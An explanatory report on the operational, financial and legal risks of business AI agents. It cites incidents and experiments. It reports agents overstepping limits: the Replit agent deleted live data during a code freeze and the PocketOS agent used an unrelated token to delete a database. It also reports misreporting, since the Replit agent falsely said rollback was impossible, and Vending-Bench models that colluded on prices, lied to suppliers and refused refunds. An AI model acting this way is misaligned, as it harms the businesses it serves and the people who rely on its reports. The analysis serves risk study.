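# Operational, financial and legal risks of AI agents in business

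## What a company hands over when it deploys an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal, choosing and carrying out actions without a person approving each one. Companies use agents to answer customers, pay refunds, change live software, buy goods and screen job applicants. As it would for an employee doing this work, a company has to decide which accounts and records the agent can reach, how much it can do before a person checks its work, and which of its actions commit the company. An agent that acts wrongly can halt the company's operations, cost it money or draw it into a legal dispute, sometimes before any employee notices.

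Definitions of "agent" vary. The AI company Anthropic, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions, even if a person approves each one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) counts only systems that act without a person approving each action. The narrower definition is more useful for studying losses, because an approval step gives someone the chance to catch an error before it takes effect.

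### How an agent works

An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Software gives the model a goal, the company's instructions and a list of tools, each of which does one thing, such as looking up an order or paying a refund. The model outputs a request to use a tool, and the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then uses the result to choose the next step, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete or a limit stops it. The programmer Simon Willison, whom Anthropic cites, describes an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

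Suppose a customer tells a shop that a kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, compares the delivery date with the returns policy, asks for a photograph, calls the refund tool with an amount, reads the payment system's confirmation and replies to the customer. Nobody wrote that sequence in advance. If the customer had bought two kettles, the model would have to infer which one was broken, and every later step would depend on that inference. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at the hearing-aid company Starkey, warns in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) that an agent can make a wrong decision worse by taking further actions based on it.

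A chatbot that only answers questions has no such tools and produces only text, but its mistakes can still cost a company money. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes how an Air Canada chatbot wrongly offered a customer a discounted bereavement fare in 2022, and how a tribunal held the airline responsible in 2024. An agent with a refund tool can make the same mistake and also send the money immediately, which the chatbot could not do.

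Companies have relied for decades on automation that acts by fixed rules, such as refunding the price if a return arrives within 30 days and the item scans as undamaged. It does the same thing every time and stops at any case its rules do not cover. According to Blycha and colleagues, an agent's plan comes from a probabilistic model trained on data, which makes its behaviour harder to predict. Companies want agents because such a model can interpret inputs that fixed rules cannot handle, such as a rambling email or a photograph of a dented box. But the unpredictability makes agents harder to test. An auditor can find a bad rule by reading it, whereas an agent may handle a thousand returns correctly and mishandle the next because the customer phrased the complaint differently.

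By late 2026, agents were doing this kind of work in large companies. Unilever receives roughly 20 million orders a year, and about one in ten comes in as an email, a PDF, a spreadsheet or a photograph of a paper form. According to PYMNTS's *Unilever Cuts Order Processing to 90 Seconds With AI Agents* (2026), five agents now read, check and enter such an order in about 90 seconds, down from 15 to 20 minutes. *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026) describes an Amazon customer-service product whose agents can verify an order, confirm that the wrong item arrived, generate a return address and issue the refund. They pass the case to a person if the refund exceeds the company's limit or the case needs human judgement.

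Seller Assistant, another Amazon product, began in 2023 by answering questions from merchants on Amazon's marketplace. Amazon later let it act when a seller asked. Since September 2026, it has also been able to monitor stock levels and competitors' prices around the clock, and to restock products and change prices within limits the seller sets, according to *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin* (Westmoreland, 2026).

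These accounts of what the products do come mostly from the companies that sell or use them, and they don't include error rates. Software development is still by far the largest use. In a sample of about a million tool calls made through Anthropic's public interface in late 2025 and early 2026, software engineering made up nearly half, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few percent. The sample comes from one developer and gives extra weight to jobs with many small steps, such as coding.

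### A retailer's agent

The rest of this discussion uses a hypothetical but ordinary example. A retailer deploys an agent that handles 10,000 refunds a month, averaging $40 each, and reorders stock from suppliers. The refunds total $400,000 a month, or $4.8 million a year, but each is too small to draw a manager's attention. The stock orders are fewer and much larger. The retailer has instructed the agent in writing to issue refunds of up to $200 on its own and to send anything above that to an employee.

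### Autonomy, permission and authority

An agent's autonomy is the number of steps it takes without a person involved. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) sets out five levels of autonomy that fit business use. The refund examples are the retailer's.

| Level | What the system does | A refund at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Retrieves, summarises or classifies, and changes nothing | Finds the order and summarises the complaint for a clerk |
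| Draft | Writes a recommendation that a person carries out | Suggests refunding $40, which the clerk then pays |
| Prepare | Sets up an action that a person approves | Fills in the refund form and waits for the clerk to submit it |
| Bounded execution | Carries out reversible or low-risk actions within a policy and a budget | Pays refunds up to $200 and sends larger ones to the clerk |
| High-autonomy execution | Carries out high-impact work under monitoring, with the means to roll it back | Pays every refund, whatever the amount |

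Only the last two levels involve an agent in the strict sense, because at the first three the system can affect the business only through a person.

An agent's level of autonomy is largely a choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out that companies make the same distinction with their staff, who may need a manager's approval for tasks they are able to do alone. Their employer, ExxonMobil, runs a data-engineering agent at a lower level of autonomy than its abilities allow. Zheng and colleagues expect most business applications to stay at levels where a person does the work, makes the decision or supervises the agent.

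An agent's autonomy can also increase without anyone at the company deciding to increase it. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they have partly replaced approving each action with watching the agent and stepping in. Across the wider sample of tool calls, 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound because the automated classifier sometimes detected involvement where there was none.

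Permission here means what the agent is technically able to do with its accounts, credentials and tools. (Zheng and colleagues use the word for what a company allows.) The retailer's instructions limit refunds to $200, but if the agent's credential for the payment system lets it issue refunds of any size, its permission has no limit, and the model may or may not follow the instructions. An IBM executive described a failure of this kind to Digital Today, in which a customer-service agent approved refunds that the company's policy ruled out. A $200 cap in the payment system would restrict the agent's permission to what the retailer's policy allows.

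Permission and autonomy vary independently. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) incorporates this distinction into its scheme for controlling agents. The retailer could let its agent submit refunds of any amount but have a clerk approve each one, which combines wide permission with low autonomy. Or it could let the agent pay refunds of up to $20 without approval, which combines narrow permission with high autonomy.

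Authority is the legal effect that the agent's acts can have on the company's behalf. The word "agent" can confuse here, because lawyers have long used it for a person who can create legal relations between another person, the principal, and third parties. An AI agent is not a person in law, but a customer or supplier who deals with one will want to know whether the company is legally bound by the result.

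An agent's authority can be narrower than its permissions. A supplier's ordering website may accept an order of any size from the retailer's agent, while the contract between the two companies reserves orders above $50,000 for the purchasing manager. Authority can also be wider than permission, as when the refund tool stops at $200 but the agent writes to a customer that the retailer will refund $600. The agent cannot pay that amount, but the retailer may well owe it, depending on the rules of apparent authority.

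Blycha and colleagues illustrate the gap with two hypothetical payment agents, one acting for a bank and the other for the bank's corporate customer. Access keys let each agent connect to the other's systems and determine what it can technically do there. The limits on the bank's payments, the customer's delegation and the credit agreement between the companies are recorded on paper and in separate systems, which neither agent can read while it works. A payment can go through without a technical fault and still leave the companies in dispute over whether anyone authorised it. Under *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying agents in organisations, a company needs three things before deployment, none of which establishes the others: evidence that the technology can do the job, permission under law, contract and its own policy, and a decision by someone accountable to accept the remaining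 risk.

### The parties

Several companies are usually involved in one agent. The model developer trains the language model. The product vendor builds the agent around it, including the tools, the default settings and the screens staff use to monitor it. Both are developers in the broad sense, and one company may fill both roles. The deployer uses the agent in its business. With Seller Assistant, Anthropic makes the underlying Claude models, Amazon makes the product, and the merchant who switches on automatic restocking is the deployer. Amazon also runs the marketplace where that merchant trades, so its interests in the outcome go beyond those of a software supplier.

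Inside the deployer, employees write the agent's instructions, grant its credentials and handle the cases it passes on. They may also bring in their own agents. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations already contain unapproved agents, often without their directors' knowledge. Third parties are anyone outside the chain whom the agent's actions affect, such as a customer waiting for a refund, a supplier receiving an order or an applicant rejected by a screening agent.

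No one in the chain sees everything that happens. Anthropic cannot reliably tell which requests to its public interface belong to the same task, so it sees individual actions without the sequence they form. The retailer has that sequence in its own records, but it did not train the model and cannot easily tell why the model took one step rather than another.

An agent is not a legal party, owns nothing and cannot pay damages, so a person or a company must bear any loss. Under consumer law guidance from the United Kingdom's competition regulator, the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible if an agent it uses does something illegal. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the business is responsible as it would be for an employee's conduct, even if another company designed or supplied the agent.

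### Operational, financial and legal exposure

Exposure is the loss a company could suffer from an agent's actions, whether or not it has yet occurred. It takes three forms, according to how the loss reaches the company:

- Operational exposure is disruption to the company's own work, such as systems that stop, records that disappear, or staff who drop other tasks to repair the damage.
- Financial exposure is money that the agent's action pays out, commits or forgoes.
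- Legal exposure is what the company could owe to others or to the state because of the action, including damages, fines and contracts it has to honour.

Operational, financial and legal risks overlap, since a broken system and a lost lawsuit both cost money. An estimate of the total should therefore count each cost only once, under the type of risk that it came from.

One purchase order can cause operational, financial and legal harm. Suppose a retailer needs 400 electric heaters at $30 each, and the supplier has just changed its catalogue so that one unit means a case of ten. The retailer's agent orders 400 units, the supplier's website accepts the order, and 4,000 heaters arrive at a warehouse with room for 400. Operations suffer because staff stop unloading other deliveries to find space, and goods that were selling well run out. The bill is $120,000 instead of the planned $12,000, and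 if the 3,600 surplus heaters sell for half of what they cost, the retailer loses $54,000 on them. If it refuses to pay, the supplier can sue on the contract, and the outcome will depend partly on whether the agent had authority to place an order of that size. Customers who paid for goods that the crowded warehouse cannot send out may also have claims.

Digital Today reports that a drinks maker's AI system failed to recognise new holiday labels on the company's products and kept ordering more production, leaving the company with hundreds of thousands of surplus units.

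The retailer became exposed when it gave the agent a login to the supplier's website with no limit on order size, well before the heaters arrived. Even a limit on each action does little to cap the total. An agent that issues 10,000 refunds a month, with a limit of $200 on each, could still pay out $2 million a month, five times what the retailer expects to spend. *AI-GRACE* therefore recommends that companies authorise an agent's actions both individually and as a whole, taking into account their sequence and combined exposure.

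## Operational harm: deletions, outages and other actions that cannot be undone

Operational harm is damage an agent does to a company's own systems, data or service. A warehouse full of unwanted heaters is one example, but most well-documented cases involve coding agents and live databases. The size of the harm depends mainly on how much the agent's credentials let it access, how fast it acts, whether the company can reverse the action, and how soon someone notices.

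An agent's credentials limit the damage it can do. If the retailer's agent can write only to the refund records, it cannot erase the product catalogue by mistake. Speed also matters, because a person can interrupt a job that takes an hour but not one that takes a few seconds.

Reversibility is the extent to which a company can restore the state that existed before an agent's action. Restoring a backup loses all changes made since the backup was taken, whether that was last night or three months ago, and may take hours. Many systems also hold deleted data for a set period before erasing it, so a deletion may be reversible only if someone notices within that period. A backup can restore lost data, but it cannot withdraw customer records that an agent has already sent to a stranger, or make up for the hours when a website was down.

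Small errors that go unnoticed can be harder to reverse than a large deletion. Suppose a retailer's agent updates stock records and wrongly marks 2% of returned goods as fit for resale. If nobody notices until a stock count three months later, 10,000 returns a month will have produced 600 wrong entries, scattered among thousands of correct ones. Restoring a backup from before the errors began would also erase the correct entries made since, so staff would have to check the goods by hand.

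### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with Replit's agent, which writes and runs software from plain-language requests. According to SaaStr, the app's database held 1,206 records of executives and nearly 1,200 company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing, and his instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. The freeze existed only as text in those instructions, so the agent could still change the database. Lemkin had assumed that the preview version of his app ran on separate test data, but Replit used one database for both testing and the live app. When some queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands and erased the live records. SaaStr later wrote that Replit's architecture gave users no way to enforce a code freeze.

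The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not roll back the change. He tried the rollback anyway and got his data back, as Jack Vanlightly recounts on his blog. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide stated that the rollback feature covered database changes. SaaStr says the agent was wrong because it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that Replit could restore.

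SFist (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. Within days, Replit began giving each app separate test and live databases. It also started work on a mode that lets users discuss plans with the agent without letting it change anything.

The Stack was sceptical, describing the app as a quickly built pet project that was hardly a "production" system and noting that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. The lasting damage was probably small, since the app was new and the data was recovered, but an established business with the same arrangement could have lost far more.

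### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He describes this sequence:

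1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. To do so it needed a token, a string of characters that serves as a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains.
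4. The agent sent Railway a single deletion request through its API, the interface that Railway provides for other programs. Railway's system carried out the request without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume contained the live database. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so Crane lost access to both in nine seconds.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The newest backup he could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

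Railway recovered the deleted data. In the company's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was running again with all its data. He explained that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) puts the outage at 30 hours and the recovery at two days after the deletion.

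The deletion turned out to be reversible, but PocketOS's customers still spent a Saturday without their records. When a person deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing the data, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately, with no undo option. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. Crane noticed the deletion quickly, so the delay would have given him almost two days to reverse it and spared customers the disruption.

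Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could restrict Railway's tokens. Crane wrote that every token gives full control and that customers cannot narrow it. According to Abdelwahab, customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but PocketOS's token covered the whole account. He conceded that Railway's setup process made the broadest token the easiest to create and did not make the choice clear. Abdelwahab answered only part of the complaint, because Crane also wanted tokens limited by operation, so that one made for managing domains could not delete a volume. The only option Abdelwahab describes with permissions that specific is for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.

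Later retellings contain errors. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found a key to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Crane and Abdelwahab both describe a Railway token, and the command they both published was sent to Railway's address. Mallett wrongly states that Anthropic operates Cursor. Another company made Cursor, and Anthropic supplied the model.

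Crane also published what he called the agent's confession. When he asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This is weak evidence of the cause, because the model composed the explanation after the event, in reply to an accusing question. The agent also quoted a safety rule against destructive commands, but the rule as quoted covers git, a tool for tracking versions of code. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, although it clearly violates the spirit of the rule. Crane concluded that a company cannot rely on written rules as its only protection, and the Replit case supports his conclusion.

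A company may not recover all the data an agent destroys. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed data that backups only partly restored.

### Disputed cases at Amazon and TV4

Everyone agreed that an agent had deleted the data at Replit and PocketOS, but Amazon disputes the blame for an outage in December 2025. According to Reuters' summary of a Financial Times report, an AWS system was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". An unnamed source quoted by PC Gamer said the engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without intervention.

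Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a role with the wrong access settings, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It added that the outage affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had inquired about it.

The two accounts are compatible, since the agent could have chosen a drastic fix and the faulty role could have allowed it. There are reasons to doubt both, because Amazon sells Kiro and the newspaper's sources were anonymous. Neither account mentions lost data. Rebuilding the environment could restore the service, but the harm was the downtime, which could not be undone.

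In one Swedish case, there may have been no AI agent at all. On October 14, 2026, the newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an agent had deleted the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Its unnamed sources claimed that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server that held the edited episodes. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and knew nothing about AI involvement, according to Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*.

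TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, soon denied that an agent had acted on its own. She blamed human error and a failed backup. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, pointed out that her wording did not rule out AI involvement altogether. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported on October 19 that TV4 had since investigated and found that a person had made the mistake and AI had played no part. The finding is the broadcaster's own, but it is better evidence than an anonymous claim.

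The raw footage survived, but the editors had to recut the whole season, and TV4 moved the premiere from November to 2027. A company that lets its backups fail risks this kind of loss whether a person or an agent deletes the files.

Two days after Lindqvist's denial, Utley (2026) still attributed the deletion to AI in the headline *An Entire Season Of The Challenge Reportedly Got Deleted By AI*. A researcher collecting cases from that week's headlines would have counted an agent incident that, on the best evidence, never happened.

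### Cyera's collection of incidents

The largest count of such cases comes from Cyera, a company that sells data-security products. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), its researchers gathered 7,246 public records, dated September 2023 to May 2026, from two incident trackers, safety research, the security press and online forums where developers discuss failures. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, select the relevant ones and sort them, then reviewed the results by hand.

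That left 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of them, according to Cyera, an autonomous AI system harmed an organisation without any outside attacker. The report divides its cases as follows.

| Type of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Deletion of data or code | 65 |
| Weak access controls, bypassed safeguards or agents that gained extra privileges | 59 |
| Disruption of a service or of physical operations | 30 |
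| Corruption of data or results that nobody notices at first | 23 |
| Exposure of data or secrets | 22 |
| Money lost or wasted | 19 |

These figures add up to 218, not 188. Some cases may belong to two types, but Halamish and Tokarev do not explain the difference. The operational categories (deletion, disruption and unnoticed corruption) account for 118 of the 218.

The evidence behind the cases varies widely. One case rests on a single user's post on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. The user wrote that Claude Code had deleted much of a Windows drive after being left unattended for about 40 minutes. Other cases only loosely count as damage by an agent. Halamish and Tokarev include robotaxis that froze and stranded their passengers, and an AI customer-service system at Sears that exposed customer records through a publicly accessible database. They attribute the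 Sears exposure to badly configured storage or access controls, so it may not have involved any action by an agent. They also write that PocketOS lost some data permanently, although Railway had announced a month earlier that it had recovered everything.

Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a series of posts promoting the launch of its product Agent Guardian, so Cyera has a commercial reason to count cases generously. The collection is still useful for showing what kinds of failure happen, but its totals are less reliable.

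### Why incident lists give no failure rate

A company could not work out how likely its own agent is to do damage from even a perfect list of 188 cases, because nobody knows how many actions agents took over the same period. The rate would be about one incident per 530,000 actions if agents took 100 million actions, and about one per 53 million if they took 10 billion.

For the same reason, a rising count does not necessarily mean that agents are becoming more dangerous. Cyera found 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp increase from December. Halamish and Tokarev call the trend alarming but link it to companies' rapid adoption of coding agents. If, for example, incidents rose tenfold while agents' actions rose twentyfold, the risk per action would halve.

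The count of incidents is also unreliable, because a case is listed only if someone makes it public. Dramatic stories spread easily. In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, based on one Reddit post that its author had since removed. A company that quickly restores a database has little reason to tell anyone, and a company with corrupted stock records may not know that it has a problem. Halamish and Tokarev believe they are seeing only a fraction of the cases, especially of those involving exposed secrets and excessive access. They may be right, but the number of missing cases is unknown.

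Lists can also preserve early mistakes. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page on Replit records "significant data loss", although Lemkin recovered his data. The same phrase appears in the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Cyera used both organisations' trackers as sources, so an error in one list can spread to another.

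A company deciding whether to replace an engineer with an agent needs to know which causes more damage doing the same work with the same access. None of the published accounts of these incidents makes this comparison. Amazon is surely right that a person with the same faulty role could have caused an outage, and TV4's investigation found a person responsible for its deletion. But neither example shows how often people make such mistakes.

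Abdelwahab argues that agents make mistakes differently from engineers. He says an engineer knows that live and test systems differ even when the software treats them alike, and stops to ask for help after a mistake, while an agent tends to carry on. This is a hosting company's impression of its customers' agents, and the company, Railway, had reason to direct attention away from its own API. But it does fit the PocketOS case, where the agent met a minor obstacle and looked for another credential instead of asking.

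A company can measure its own agent's ordinary error rate because its logs record how many tasks the agent handled. If the retailer checks a random 500 of its 10,000 monthly refunds and finds ten mistakes, the rate is around 2%. Rare disasters are much harder to measure. If the agent processes 10,000 refunds in a month without destroying any records, and each refund carries the same independent risk, the retailer can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about one in 3,300 (statisticians' "rule of three" divides three by the number of trials). A risk just under that limit would still cause about three incidents a month. After a year of 120,000 refunds without an incident, the limit falls to one in 40,000, which still allows for about three incidents a year.

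## Financial loss: how agents' errors add up

A company that knows how often its agent makes ordinary mistakes can estimate what they will cost. The expected loss is the average over many months:

expected loss = number of actions × probability of an error × average loss per error

Suppose the retailer's agent pays 0.5% of its 10,000 monthly refunds twice. That makes 50 errors at $40 each, or $2,000 a month. When errors differ in cost, the retailer can apply the formula to each kind and add the results. If the agent also places 20 stock orders a month, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of a mistake as expensive as the $54,000 heater order, those mistakes add an average of $1,080 a month. Errors in 20 orders would then cost the retailer about half as much as errors in 10,000 refunds, even though the agent makes fewer mistakes per order.

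The loss per error is often the hardest of the three numbers to estimate. Some customers will send back a duplicate refund if the retailer asks, but asking takes staff time. An agent can also err in the retailer's favour. If it wrongly refuses a $40 refund, the payment records show a saving, but the retailer loses money later, when the customer disputes the charge with the bank or shops elsewhere.

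### Errors over many steps

One action may depend on dozens of earlier steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, its chance of finishing n steps without an error is p^n.

| Chance of getting one step right | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Errors are independent if the chance of an error at one step does not depend on what happens at the others. In practice, errors cluster because some jobs are harder than others. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of its jobs and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. It still averages 99% per step, but it finishes 68% of 50-step jobs without an error, compared with 61% if errors were independent. Nearly two in three of the harder jobs contain at least one error.

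The formula also leaves out the agent's ability to fix its mistakes. It gives the chance of making no mistakes, which is lower than the chance that the job turns out well. If the agent mistypes an order number and the shop's software rejects it, the agent can read the error message and look the number up again. If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps but fixes nine in ten of them before they do harm, only 0.1% of steps have harmful errors, and about 95% of its 50-step jobs come out right.

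Recovery depends on whether the step can be reversed, and a payment that has left the account may not be reversible. Trying to repair an error can also make things worse. PocketOS's agent, for example, deleted a database while trying to fix a mismatched credential. A company therefore learns more by checking a sample of finished jobs than by multiplying the error rates of single steps.

### Scattered errors and shared faults

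Two agents with the same expected loss can pose very different risks. If one agent pays a random 0.5% of the retailer's refunds twice, it will make between 36 and 64 errors in about 95% of months. The monthly loss will then be roughly $1,440 to $2,560, which the retailer can budget for as it does for shoplifting.

Now suppose another agent normally makes no errors, but once in 200 months, on average, a fault makes it pay every refund twice. The expected loss is again $2,000 a month, but it comes from a single loss of $400,000. A rare loss like this, far larger than the average one, is called a tail loss. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the monthly loss varies, is about $280 for the scattered errors and $28,000 for the shared fault. A retailer could easily miss this risk in its past results, because about three in four retailers with the faulty agent would go five years without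 losing anything.

Using one model for all the work makes the shared fault more likely. Twenty human clerks read a returns policy in slightly different ways, and if one misreads it, the mistake affects about 500 refunds a month. Copies of one model with the same instructions tend to misread the same sentence the same way, in every case where it applies. A developer's update can change all the copies overnight. A customer who finds wording that gets an undeserved refund can share it with others. Many companies use the same few models, so one fault could also hit several of them in the same week, which is why insurers worry about it.

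Adding a second copy of the agent as a checker may not help much, because a checker that misreads requests the same way will approve most of the same mistakes. But if the agent wrongly pays 0.5% of refunds, a checker with independent judgement that misses one error in ten would reduce that to 0.05%, cutting the monthly loss from $2,000 to $200 before the cost of checking.

However, a single correction can repair a shared fault in every copy, and the fault may also be easier to notice. Paying every refund twice would cost the retailer about $13,000 a day, so an alarm on total daily refunds could limit the loss to a small part of the $400,000.

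### Knight Capital, August 2012

The stock broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a fault in its automated trading software, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings. The software followed fixed rules and involved no AI, but the case is a well-documented example of automated errors building up faster than the people in charge could respond.

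Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, but did not retest Power Peg. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the system's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg.

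On August 1, orders with that setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' requests. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost roughly $10 million a minute.

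Knight could have caught the fault earlier. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read such messages. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it. While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and those servers then malfunctioned in the same way.

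The fault multiplied the number of actions, so an estimate based on the number of customer orders would have missed this loss. A limit on the size of each trade would not have stopped it, since the average trade was only about 100 shares. Knight needed an automatic limit on the total size of its trades, and the SEC faulted it for not having one. Knight agreed to a $12 million settlement (SEC, 2013).

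An AI agent usually acts more slowly than trading software, because it has to wait for a model to produce each step. But a company can run many copies at once, so their errors can still add up quickly.

### Project Vend

Companies rarely publish what their agents' financial mistakes cost, so the most detailed evidence comes from experiments. In the first phase of *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, called Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose products and suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers by chat, while Andon Labs staff stocked the shop.

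The shop lost money, mostly because Claudius set bad prices and let customers talk it into discounts and free items. It offered Anthropic's employees 25% off, although they made up almost all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it resumed within days. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. The shop's value fell most sharply after employees started asking for tungsten cubes as a joke. Claudius quoted prices without checking costs, bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

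The discounts were like the scattered errors in the formula, each small and fairly predictable. The cubes were closer to a shared fault, because the same habit of quoting prices before checking caused losses on a whole series of sales.

In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Claudius now had better tools, including an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, even as the business grew to several machines in San Francisco, New York and London.

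Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money in spite of the manager, which shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. This is only one small shop, but the result is what one would expect when an agent and its checker run on the same model.

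Both agents also nearly agreed to sell an employee 400 pounds of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. A colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and they dropped the plan.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from better models. Anthropic changed the tools and instructions at the same time, and thought making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting was among the most effective changes. The customers had also grown tired of haggling. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal were less forgiving when Anthropic let them try the system. Futurism reports that the agent started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

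### Vending-Bench

A simulation allows a fairer comparison of models, because each one faces the same task. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. Andon Labs tells the agent that it will be judged solely on its bank balance at the end.

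Newer models have generally made much more money. Grok 4.3 finished with an average of $35, while Grok 4.7, three versions later, averaged $10,537. OpenAI's scores rose from $7,524 for GPT-5.5 to $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, the highest score as of September 2026. That is about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

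Anthropic's models have improved less steadily. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 and its successor, Opus 5.5, averaged $9,235, although the gap is smaller than the $2,094 margin Andon Labs gives for Opus 5 alone. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the model recognised the test and recalled details of the paper describing it. It treated a supplier's closure as a trap, bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its score may therefore be a poor guide to how it would run a real shop.

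Andon Labs also records how the models make their money. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had access to the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. The table combines the average balances with findings from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Some of the conduct in the table comes from Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run competing machines at one location and can email each other.

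| Model | Average balance, working alone | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about thirty times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |

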